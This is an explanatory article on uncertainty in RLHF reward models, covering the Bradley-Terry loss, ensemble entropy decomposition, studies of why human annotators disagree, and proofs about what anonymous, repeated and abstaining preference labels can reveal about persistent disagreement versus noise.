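# Separating model uncertainty from human disagreement in reward models

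## Reward models, preference labels and three sources of uncertainty

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to give numerical scores to responses to prompts. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that score higher. The human judgements are usually preference labels. To make one, a person called an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and states which is better.

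A reward model gives the probability that an annotator will prefer one response to another. A probability near one half can have different causes. The model may have seen too little data to predict which response people prefer. People may have settled but opposing views of the pair, or each person may be answering more or less at random, so that the same annotator could give a different answer tomorrow. Researchers call the model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty and usually group the other causes as aleatoric uncertainty. Whether a reward model can estimate these sources of uncertainty separately depends on the labels it is trained on and the assumptions used to fit it.

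### How annotators produce the labels

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to collect preference labels. An annotator converses with a language model, receives two candidate responses and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers then generally reduce the grade to a binary label, with one response chosen and the other rejected, before they train the reward model. On the eight-point scale, a slight preference of 4 and a strong preference of 1 become the same label. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert includes the number of points and the tie option among the design choices that change the data.

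Preference labels are expensive. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, and describes a typical delivery period of six weeks, with the early batches losing the most data to quality problems. On a fixed budget, paying for a second annotator's opinion on one pair means leaving another pair unlabeled. A repeat label, meaning the same annotator's second answer on the same pair, looks wasteful to anyone trying to cover as many prompts as possible. Outsiders can rarely check how a developer handled this tradeoff because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

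### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores by way of a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives the modern form. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ gives scores $r_i$ that can take any value, which suits a neural network. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ the probability becomes

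$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score does not change them.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. They then adjust its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ this amounts to minimising the loss

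$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. A pair on which the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 the contribution is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Developers typically pass over the data only once, Lambert notes, to avoid overfitting.

The score then stands in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to raise the expected score of its responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the model unchanged, generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling adds a step, training the model further on the high-scoring responses. All three methods use a single number for each response, which does not show how many labels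 it is based on or how much the annotators agreed.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that labels for the same pair of responses vary only by chance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, explains that the model has one deterministic reward function, and that all the randomness is in a draw whose odds depend on the gap between the two scores. The model cannot represent two groups of people with different reward functions. If half the annotators love a response and half detest it, the best the model can do is give it the same score as its rival, as it would for two responses of identical quality.

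### One probability, three explanations

Suppose a user asks for comments on an amateur poem, and there are two candidate responses, one blunt and one encouraging. A reward model predicts a probability of 0.5 that an annotator prefers the blunt one.

One explanation is model ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data could remove. Perhaps nearly everybody prefers the encouraging response, but the training data held too few requests of this kind for the model to learn that. Another explanation is persistent disagreement, which consists of stable differences between people. Half the annotators may want bluntness and the other half encouragement, and each would give the same answer if asked again. The third is within-annotator noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question. An annotator who has no real view of the poem, or who skims, might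 pick the blunt response on Monday and the encouraging one on Thursday.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, a study of language models that stand in for human experts as judges, writes the three as terms of a sum. For a fresh rating $y$ of an item $x$, given the data $D$ collected so far,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \bar\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[\tau^2 \mid D] + \mathrm{Var}(m \mid D).$$

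Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the variance of one annotator's repeated answers, averaged over annotators, $\tau^2$ is the variance between different annotators' average scores, and $m$ is the mean of those average scores, which the model estimates imperfectly. The same arithmetic works for a preference coded as 1 for the blunt response and 0 for the encouraging one, if each annotator's average score is their probability of choosing the blunt response. The total variance is then 0.25 in each of the extreme cases, which differ only in the source of that variance.

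| Situation behind a probability of 0.5 | Within-annotator noise | Persistent disagreement | Model ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator answers at random | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Half firmly prefer each response | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All prefer the same response, and the model cannot predict which | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Real pairs mix all three sources of uncertainty, and one label from each annotator is not enough to separate noise from disagreement. Lail acknowledges this and reasonably leaves the two combined, because a study of where to send scarce expert labels needs only their sum. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the problem applies to anonymous two-way choices in general.

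The word "aleatoric" covers both terms, and much of the literature on reward models uses it that way. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, observe that preferences differ from person to person and that one person's preferences change with mood and context, and they represent both kinds of variation by the spread of a single distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls variation among annotators "aleatoric" and models their answers as noisy samples of one underlying reward, though it also treats a wide spread as a sign that the objective is ambiguous, which is a different claim. A survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, defines aleatoric uncertainty in the traditional sense, as inherent noise in the data. Because of that sense, calling disagreement between people who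 want different things "aleatoric" suggests that it is noise.

The line between noise and disagreement is also not always clear. Lambert stresses that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. An annotator who changes their mind over a month will look consistent if asked to relabel after ten minutes, but noisy if asked after ten weeks. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes stable differences of perspective from judgements that vary with an annotator's state while they work. For example, if conditions at the end of a long shift push many annotators towards the shorter response, averaging will not cancel their errors, because they all point the same way.

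### Dividing the uncertainty of an ensemble

The usual way to measure model ignorance is to train several reward models on the same task, an ensemble, and see how far their predictions diverge. Let $p_k$ be the probability of preferring $A$ according to member $k$ of $K$, let $\bar p$ be the average, and let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. Then

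$$h(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k) + I.$$

The left side is total uncertainty, and the mean entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the label, on average, from knowing which member to believe. *RewardUQ* sets out this standard decomposition for preference labels.

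If every member of the ensemble outputs 0.5 for a pair of responses, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If half the members output 0.95 for another pair and half output 0.05, the average and total entropy are the same, but each member is nearly certain. Each member's entropy is now $0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32$, or about 0.29 bits, which leaves about 0.71 bits of mutual information. A single reward model that output the average would give 0.5 for both pairs.

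In the ensemble with members at 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence means that the data have not settled what the preference probability should be, rather than that annotators fall into two camps. If the members have all learned from many labels that split evenly, they should all predict 0.5, and the disagreement among annotators appears in the mean entropy.

The decomposition has two limits even in theory. First, it counts both a firm split and random answers as aleatoric, so the full bit of mean entropy on the pair where all members output 0.5 could come from either or from any mixture of the two. Second, the formula accepts the members' probabilities as given. If all members fall back on 0.5 because a prompt is unfamiliar, it also gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 of epistemic, although the uncertainty comes from ignorance. In a similar case, Lail had a language model predict the rolls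 of three-sided dice from written descriptions, and it predicted equal chances for every side when it had no information to go on.

### Why the source matters

More labels reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty. They need not be for the same pair, since the model can learn from similar ones. In Lail's dice experiment, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052 as the model received more rolls, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the exactly known true value of 0.892. The experiment separates ignorance from chance, but because dice rolls involve no opinions, it doesn't test whether random variation in labels can be separated from real differences of opinion.

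Collecting more labels is of very little use when people are firmly split over a pair of responses. If half prefer the blunt response, the standard error on that share falls from 5 percentage points after 100 labels to 2.5 after 400, but the share remains a half. The developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement. They can preserve it, for instance by having the reward model output a range of scores, or personalise the responses so that people who like bluntness get blunt ones.

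Developers can reduce noise by averaging over repeat labels or many annotators. If each annotator chooses the encouraging response with probability 0.6, enough labels will reveal that preference. If the average stays at 0.5 because nobody has a preference, the developer can safely serve either response. But two equal camps of annotators also produce an average of 0.5, and then either response will displease half the users. Mistaking this disagreement for noise is therefore harmful, and the reward model's equal scores don't distinguish the two cases.

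Saravanan and colleagues likewise recommend denoising for noisy labels and personalising for persistent disagreement. They add a case that a two-way choice hides, in which annotators would have called a tie or declined to answer. For this case, they recommend asking further questions or abstaining.

### Majority votes and soft labels

When several annotators label the same pair, developers have to combine their answers. Majority voting records only which response most annotators preferred, while a soft label records the share who preferred a given response. If six of ten choose the encouraging comment on the poem, the majority label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6.

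The effect on training follows from the loss. With a soft label $s$ and a score gap $\Delta$ it becomes

$$L = -s\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

whose derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - s$. The loss is therefore smallest where the predicted probability equals the share, which for $s = 0.6$ means a gap of about 0.41. With a majority label $s$ is 1, the derivative is negative everywhere, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the other pairs in the data and the limits on training stop the model from becoming certain. A vote of six to four thus pulls exactly as hard towards certainty as a vote of ten to nil, and the four dissenters have no influence at all.

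*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares standard Bradley-Terry training with training on majority votes, using four public datasets with several annotations per comparison: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. After preprocessing, each dataset has roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

Soft labels also lose information, though less visibly. Three out of five and sixty out of a hundred both become 0.6, but the standard error is about 22 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second, which directly affects how uncertain the model should be. Feeding in the ten labels one at a time without annotator names does not help, because their average loss is identical to the soft label's and the same reward gap minimizes it.

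Without annotator identifiers, some patterns in disagreement cannot be found. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), which concerns emotion labels rather than preferences, describes an annotator who supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Much of that person's apparent disagreement with colleagues was associated with labels they had never given. The study also discusses data in which annotators could mark an item as very unclear, which they did in 3,411 of 211,225 rows. A forced choice between two responses would have turned each of those into a preference. For the poem, if the data record only a share of 0.5 from ten annotators, we cannot check whether the five who chose bluntness also chose it on the next poem, or whether they would choose it again on this one.

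## Studies of annotators: why preference labels conflict

Two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, include the individual labels that a majority vote or a soft label would merge. Most of their prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators. The annotators chose the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five annotators. They scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between the two.

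Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released these individual labels with the help of the datasets' creators and studied why they conflict. For HelpSteer2, they treat a one-point gap between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This describes 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it had no examples of the most contested pairs.

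Agreement between annotators was low in both datasets. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

Random slips alone could produce numbers like these. Suppose all annotators prefer the same response, but each mistakenly marks the other one 10% of the time. Four annotators will then be unanimous on only 66% of pairs, and the rest will look contested even though everyone has the same preference. If annotators slip 24% of the time and each option is the better one equally often, kappa falls to about 0.27. To find out whether people want different things, researchers need evidence about the causes of conflict or the stability of each person's answers.

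### The causes researchers assign

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading the prompts and responses in 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset, and they listed ten. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement. The percentages for each dataset total about 160 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
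|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | They follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | One has much more detail or explanation | 38% | 44% |
| Format | They use lists, headings or paragraphs differently | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | They differ in literary style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | They suit readers with different expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | They differ in caution about a risky request | 16% | 0% |
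| Capabilities | One declines the task as impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One fulfils the request and the other is a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | They refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | At least one has mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Differences of style are the most common cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotators' errors, and they train reward models that output a distribution of scores. How often each cause appears also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness, which probably explains why safety and competing refusals are common causes in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

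The coding is imperfect evidence of what annotators wanted. The researchers inferred each cause from the text without asking the annotators. Their agreement on the exact set of causes for a pair was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They also coded only pairs that diverged, so the coding can't show whether large differences in length are just as common when annotators agree. If they are, length explains less of the conflict than 38% or 44% suggests.

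In natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, linguists had already listed reasons for conflicting labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected explanations from ordinary annotators and found that their reasons differed substantially from the linguists'. Labels often conflicted because annotators were judging the truth of different parts of the text. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

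People's own explanations are not fully reliable either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. In four trials per person, the justification page displayed the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person praised a swapped answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star as "specific and accurate", although it describes Lucifer as a planet. The page displayed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory. The experiment measures whether people notice a substitution, not whether they would make the same choice again, but it is a good reason to distrust explanations that people give afterwards.

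### Whether annotators would answer the same way again

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion assumes that annotators have preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with the answers they gave when asked again. Someone with no opinion may answer just to be cooperative, and Converse called such an answer a non-attitude. Others form a preference during the task from whatever consideration comes to mind first.

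Repeat labels from the same annotator would show how common such answers are, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have them. They used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, in which some annotators happened to rate an identical exchange more than once. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same prompt and response, from the same model, differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

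Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures to read or understand the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, these are judgements about the text, made without knowing what the annotator was thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the cases were selected for being contradictory.

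They do report a broader rate of inconsistency in PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 19.9%. However, only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. Nearly all the others had the same prompt but different responses, which an annotator may have good reason to score differently.

A test with reworded prompts is more informative. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of these prompts that they judged to be equivalent requests in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

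Annotators' ratings were unstable in two different ways. Between two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22.2% of annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out and the mean moved by only 1.1. Between two requests to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% changed their ratings by that much, and the mean fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Averaging over more people would remove the variation in the first example but not the shift in the second. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so some annotators may have thought one reactor request was more dangerous than the other.

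Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency without repeat labels, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided the variation in each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

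That interpretation is doubtful for this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts that range from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who rates mild questions about self-harm low and dangerous ones high will have widely varying ratings within that theme. The measure can therefore count someone as inconsistent for making the distinctions the task requires.

The size of the effect is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes by panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Together these make 28 reversals, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the headline figure comes from.

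Other studies have planned repeats, but for different kinds of judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. Individual annotators were highly consistent, but they agreed much less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Persistent disagreement would be expected to produce this pattern, but preferences may not be as stable as judgements of similarity.

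Moral choices may be less stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which patient should receive a kidney when only one was available. Only the order of presentation changed between sessions. The paper warns that unstable answers could misalign AI tools trained on such judgements.

There is also indirect evidence of noise in preference labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how annotators read the two responses they were comparing. Annotators who disagreed with others were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice, and the paper interprets this as indecision. An undecided annotator might well choose differently next time, but a difficult pair could also make people with firm but opposing tastes read more carefully.

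None of this is evidence that preference labels in general are invented. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, but their examples show that a label can carry almost no information about what a person wants, especially when the exchange is trivial. Zhang and colleagues' examples, such as the choice between a 356-word and a 53-word answer about necklaces, are easier to explain by lasting differences in taste. Repeat labels on the diverging pairs in MultiPref would show how far that explanation is right.

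Collecting repeat labels from the same annotator need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator's true consistency is 80%, 20 repeats measure it with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but too coarse to rank careful annotators. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) also points out that annotators may be careless, distracted or tired in the second round, which would make their preferences look less stable than they are.

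### Differences between groups

Researchers can also look for persistent disagreement by comparing groups of people, since random mistakes should not correlate with age or politics. In PluriHarms, every participant rated every prompt, so differences between groups cannot come from their having seen different prompts. Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic characteristics and 21 psychological measures. Participants who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Participants who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings.

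These differences were statistically significant but small. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. In a separate model, features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The total variance includes the large differences between harmless and dangerous prompts, so traits must account for more than 2.3% of the disagreement about a typical prompt. Even so, most of that disagreement probably remains unexplained.

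Traits also changed how people responded to particular content. For example, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation all changed how strongly child harm affected a person's rating, although race and sexual orientation did not significantly predict harm ratings overall. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a disagreement confined to one topic.

Persistent disagreement can be large even when the differences between groups are small, because demographic comparisons miss differences within groups. Two people of the same age, education and politics may have opposite, stable views on whether feedback on a poem should be blunt. Demographic comparisons can also make a difference in how groups use the scale look like a difference in values, if one group gives high numbers more freely. Demographics are also little help in finding unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found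 that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency, though that measure has the weakness described above.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't make such comparisons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The paper recommends recruiting annotators as a survey recruits respondents, by defining a target population and setting quotas for its groups. Its example of good practice is the safety dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, for which they deliberately hired annotators with a wide range of backgrounds.

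### Persistent disagreement and legitimate disagreement

Annotators can disagree consistently because some of them are wrong, so persistent disagreement is not enough reason to preserve both answers. One of the HelpSteer2 prompts in Zhang and colleagues' error category asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One response wrongly proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A mathematician will reject that response every time, while someone who doesn't know the subject may find it clear and convincing, and may prefer it every time. This error would show up as persistent disagreement in repeat labels and in a comparison of mathematicians with everyone else.

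Much of the writing in favour of preserving disagreement ignores this case. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) to mean plausible variation in annotation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. They can all hold for the necklace question, since some people like short answers and others like long ones, but not for the algorithm.

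Xu and colleagues go further and argue that label variation is worth preserving in itself, as an expression of human pluralism. They exclude errors, which they describe as labels given for invalid reasons such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. These examples don't cover a careful annotator who lacks a relevant fact. Xu and colleagues accept that errors are still hard to tell from legitimate variation in practice. They also repeat the finding that less than a quarter of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is pure error, but that estimate is no more certain than the coding by Zhang and colleagues that produced it.

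Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply a more demanding test in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They hold that only relevant disagreement is worth protecting, and that disagreement can be relevant because of what people know as well as what they value. Majority voting may discard the labels of the people who know most. They give the example of moderation systems that fail to recognise homophobic content as hate speech. If only one annotator in four recognises a coded insult, a model trained on the majority label will learn to miss it. Fazelpour and Fleisher also distinguish belonging to a group from having the knowledge its members often gain through experience, so recruiting by demographic category does not guarantee that anyone on the panel will recognise the insult.

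Other stable conflicts come from ambiguous instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who are asked which response is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may apply their own reading consistently, so repeat labels will not reveal the misunderstanding. Personalising the model to each of them would be a mistake if a clearer question would have led them to agree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions instead.

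Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable even though it is unstable. The person's choices may vary because they weigh real considerations differently on different days.

To separate these cases, researchers would have to find out why annotators chose their labels. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange their justifications as well as their verdicts. Wu's experiment suggests caution about taking justifications at face value, but researchers can also check whether the labels change after the exchange. An annotator who learns that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes has a reason to change their answer, while one who prefers short answers about necklaces will probably still prefer them after hearing the case for long ones.

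## Mathematical results: what preference labels can and cannot reveal

Without repeat labels, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence to tell stable disagreement from noise, and better statistics would not change that. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the amount of persistent disagreement is not identifiable from anonymous choices between two responses, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it. This limit comes from the labels, not the reward model, so a larger model trained on the same kind of labels has the same limit.

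### Annotator types and forced choices

In this model, every annotator has a hidden type $z$, which represents everything stable about the person that affects their answers, such as tastes, values or a particular reading of the instructions. Given a pair of responses, the annotator may prefer the first ($+1$), prefer the second ($-1$) or give no preference ($0$), which covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator finds impossible to compare. The type determines the probability of each answer, so the same annotator can label the same pair differently on different days.

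Write $m(z)$ for the average answer of type $z$, and $a(z)$ for its probability of answering 0. Three quantities then describe how annotators respond to the pair:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)].$$

The average preference $\mu$ runs from $-1$ to $1$. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance between types, which excludes variation in any one person's answers. The share of answers that favour neither response is $\alpha$, which the paper calls non-binary mass.

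Suppose annotators choose between a blunt comment on a poem ($+1$) and an encouraging one ($-1$). If every annotator chooses the blunt comment 80% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0. If 80% of annotators always choose the blunt comment and 20% always choose the encouraging one, $\mu$ is again 0.6, but $\tau$ is 0.64. Variances in this coding are four times as large as for labels coded 1 and 0, so if half the annotators always choose one comment and half always choose the other, $\tau$ is 1 instead of 0.25.

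Many interfaces force a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators with no preference then toss a fair coin. The share of labels for the first response is $(1+\mu)/2$, which contains neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$. Anonymous forced choices therefore fix $\mu$ and nothing else. The paper's main theorem gives the exact range of values that remain possible for the other two:

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

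Suppose 70% of the labels favour the blunt comment, so that $\mu$ is 0.4. Then $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.6, and if $\alpha$ is 0, $\tau$ can be anything up to 0.84. The proof constructs a population of annotators for every allowed combination. If all annotators have the same type, $\tau$ is 0. $\tau$ is highest when some people always choose the blunt comment, some always choose the encouraging one, and the rest have no preference and toss a coin. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, these groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of annotators. Half the coin tosses favour the blunt comment, which brings its share to 70%, and $\tau$ is 0.64. Mixing this population with the one where all annotators have the same type produces every value of $\tau$ between 0 and 0.64.

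When the labels split evenly, three very different populations could have produced them.

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Forced choices for the blunt comment | Annotators who contradict themselves on a repeat | Annotators who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks one or the other at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick each comment | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
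| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to tell two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Adding anonymous labels on other pairs doesn't help, because two populations can behave differently on one pair and still produce the same labels on all the others.

A developer can add assumptions about how preferences on different pairs are related, and then fit a model that estimates disagreement. The estimate will depend partly on those assumptions, and some of these models have ambiguities of their own. For example, doubling all the means and standard deviations in a Gaussian reward model doesn't change the choices it predicts.

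### What repeat labels and abstentions add

Suppose the same annotator answers the same question twice, and that the two answers are independent given the annotator's type. Each answer has mean $m(z)$, so their product has mean $m(z)^2$, and over all annotators the average product is $\mu^2 + \tau$. For two different annotators, the average product is $\mu^2$. The difference is $\tau$, so repeat labels identify persistent disagreement.

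The result is easier to use as a comparison of two rates. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the probability that two different annotators choose different responses, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the probability that one annotator does so when asked again. The product of two labels is 1 if they match and $-1$ if they differ, so its average is $1 - 2D$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

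If different annotators disagree 40% of the time and annotators contradict themselves 10% of the time, $\tau$ is twice the difference between these rates, or 0.6. The total variance of a label is twice 0.40, or 0.8, so stable differences between people account for three quarters of it. If annotators also contradicted themselves 40% of the time, $\tau$ would be 0 and all the disagreement would be noise.

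The assumption that an annotator's two answers are independent is hard to meet. An annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it just to be consistent. If memory reduced the rate of self-contradiction from 10% to 5%, the estimate of $\tau$ would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 without any change in people's tastes. A mood that lasts through both answers also raises the estimate, while a real change of taste between sessions lowers it.

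If annotators can abstain, the share who do so is a direct measure of $\alpha$. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 choose the blunt comment, 20 choose the encouraging one and 40 abstain. Then $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.2. If the 40 who abstained had been forced to choose and had tossed fair coins, the expected vote would have been 60 to 40, and the vote alone would not show that they had no preference.

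Real annotators may not toss a fair coin when they are undecided. If the 40 undecided people chose the encouraging comment three times out of four, perhaps because it appeared first, the vote would be 50 to 50 and even the estimate of $\mu$ would be wrong. Saravanan and colleagues deliberately assume a fair coin because it gives forced choices the best chance of being informative.

Abstentions provide little information about persistent disagreement. In the example with 40 abstentions, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.56. Abstentions also don't distinguish a tie from a refusal unless the interface has a separate button for each. The tie option in MultiPref provides some information about $\alpha$ but little about $\tau$.

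### The cost for a single pair

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many labels are enough to choose the right treatment for a pair: denoising, personalising, or asking further questions. Their rule compares the estimates of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ with two thresholds. The number of labels depends on the margin, which is the distance from the true values to the thresholds. For a margin of 0.1, one pair of responses and 95% confidence, the sufficient number of annotators who answer twice is

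$$\frac{32}{0.1^2}\,\ln\frac{6}{0.05} \approx 15{,}300.$$

The formulas also require about 61,300 anonymous labels and 960 labels with an abstention option. This brings the total to more than 90,000 answers about two comments on one poem, over twice the number of labels in all of MultiPref.

These figures are an upper bound on what a developer needs. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any bounded data, and the final step of the calculation loosens the bound further. Applying the paper's error bound for $\tau$ directly cuts the first two numbers to a quarter. A normal approximation gives a much lower figure still. If the labels split evenly and $\tau$ is small, about 380 annotators who each answer twice would be enough to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is still nearly a hundred times the number of annotators MultiPref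 has for each pair.

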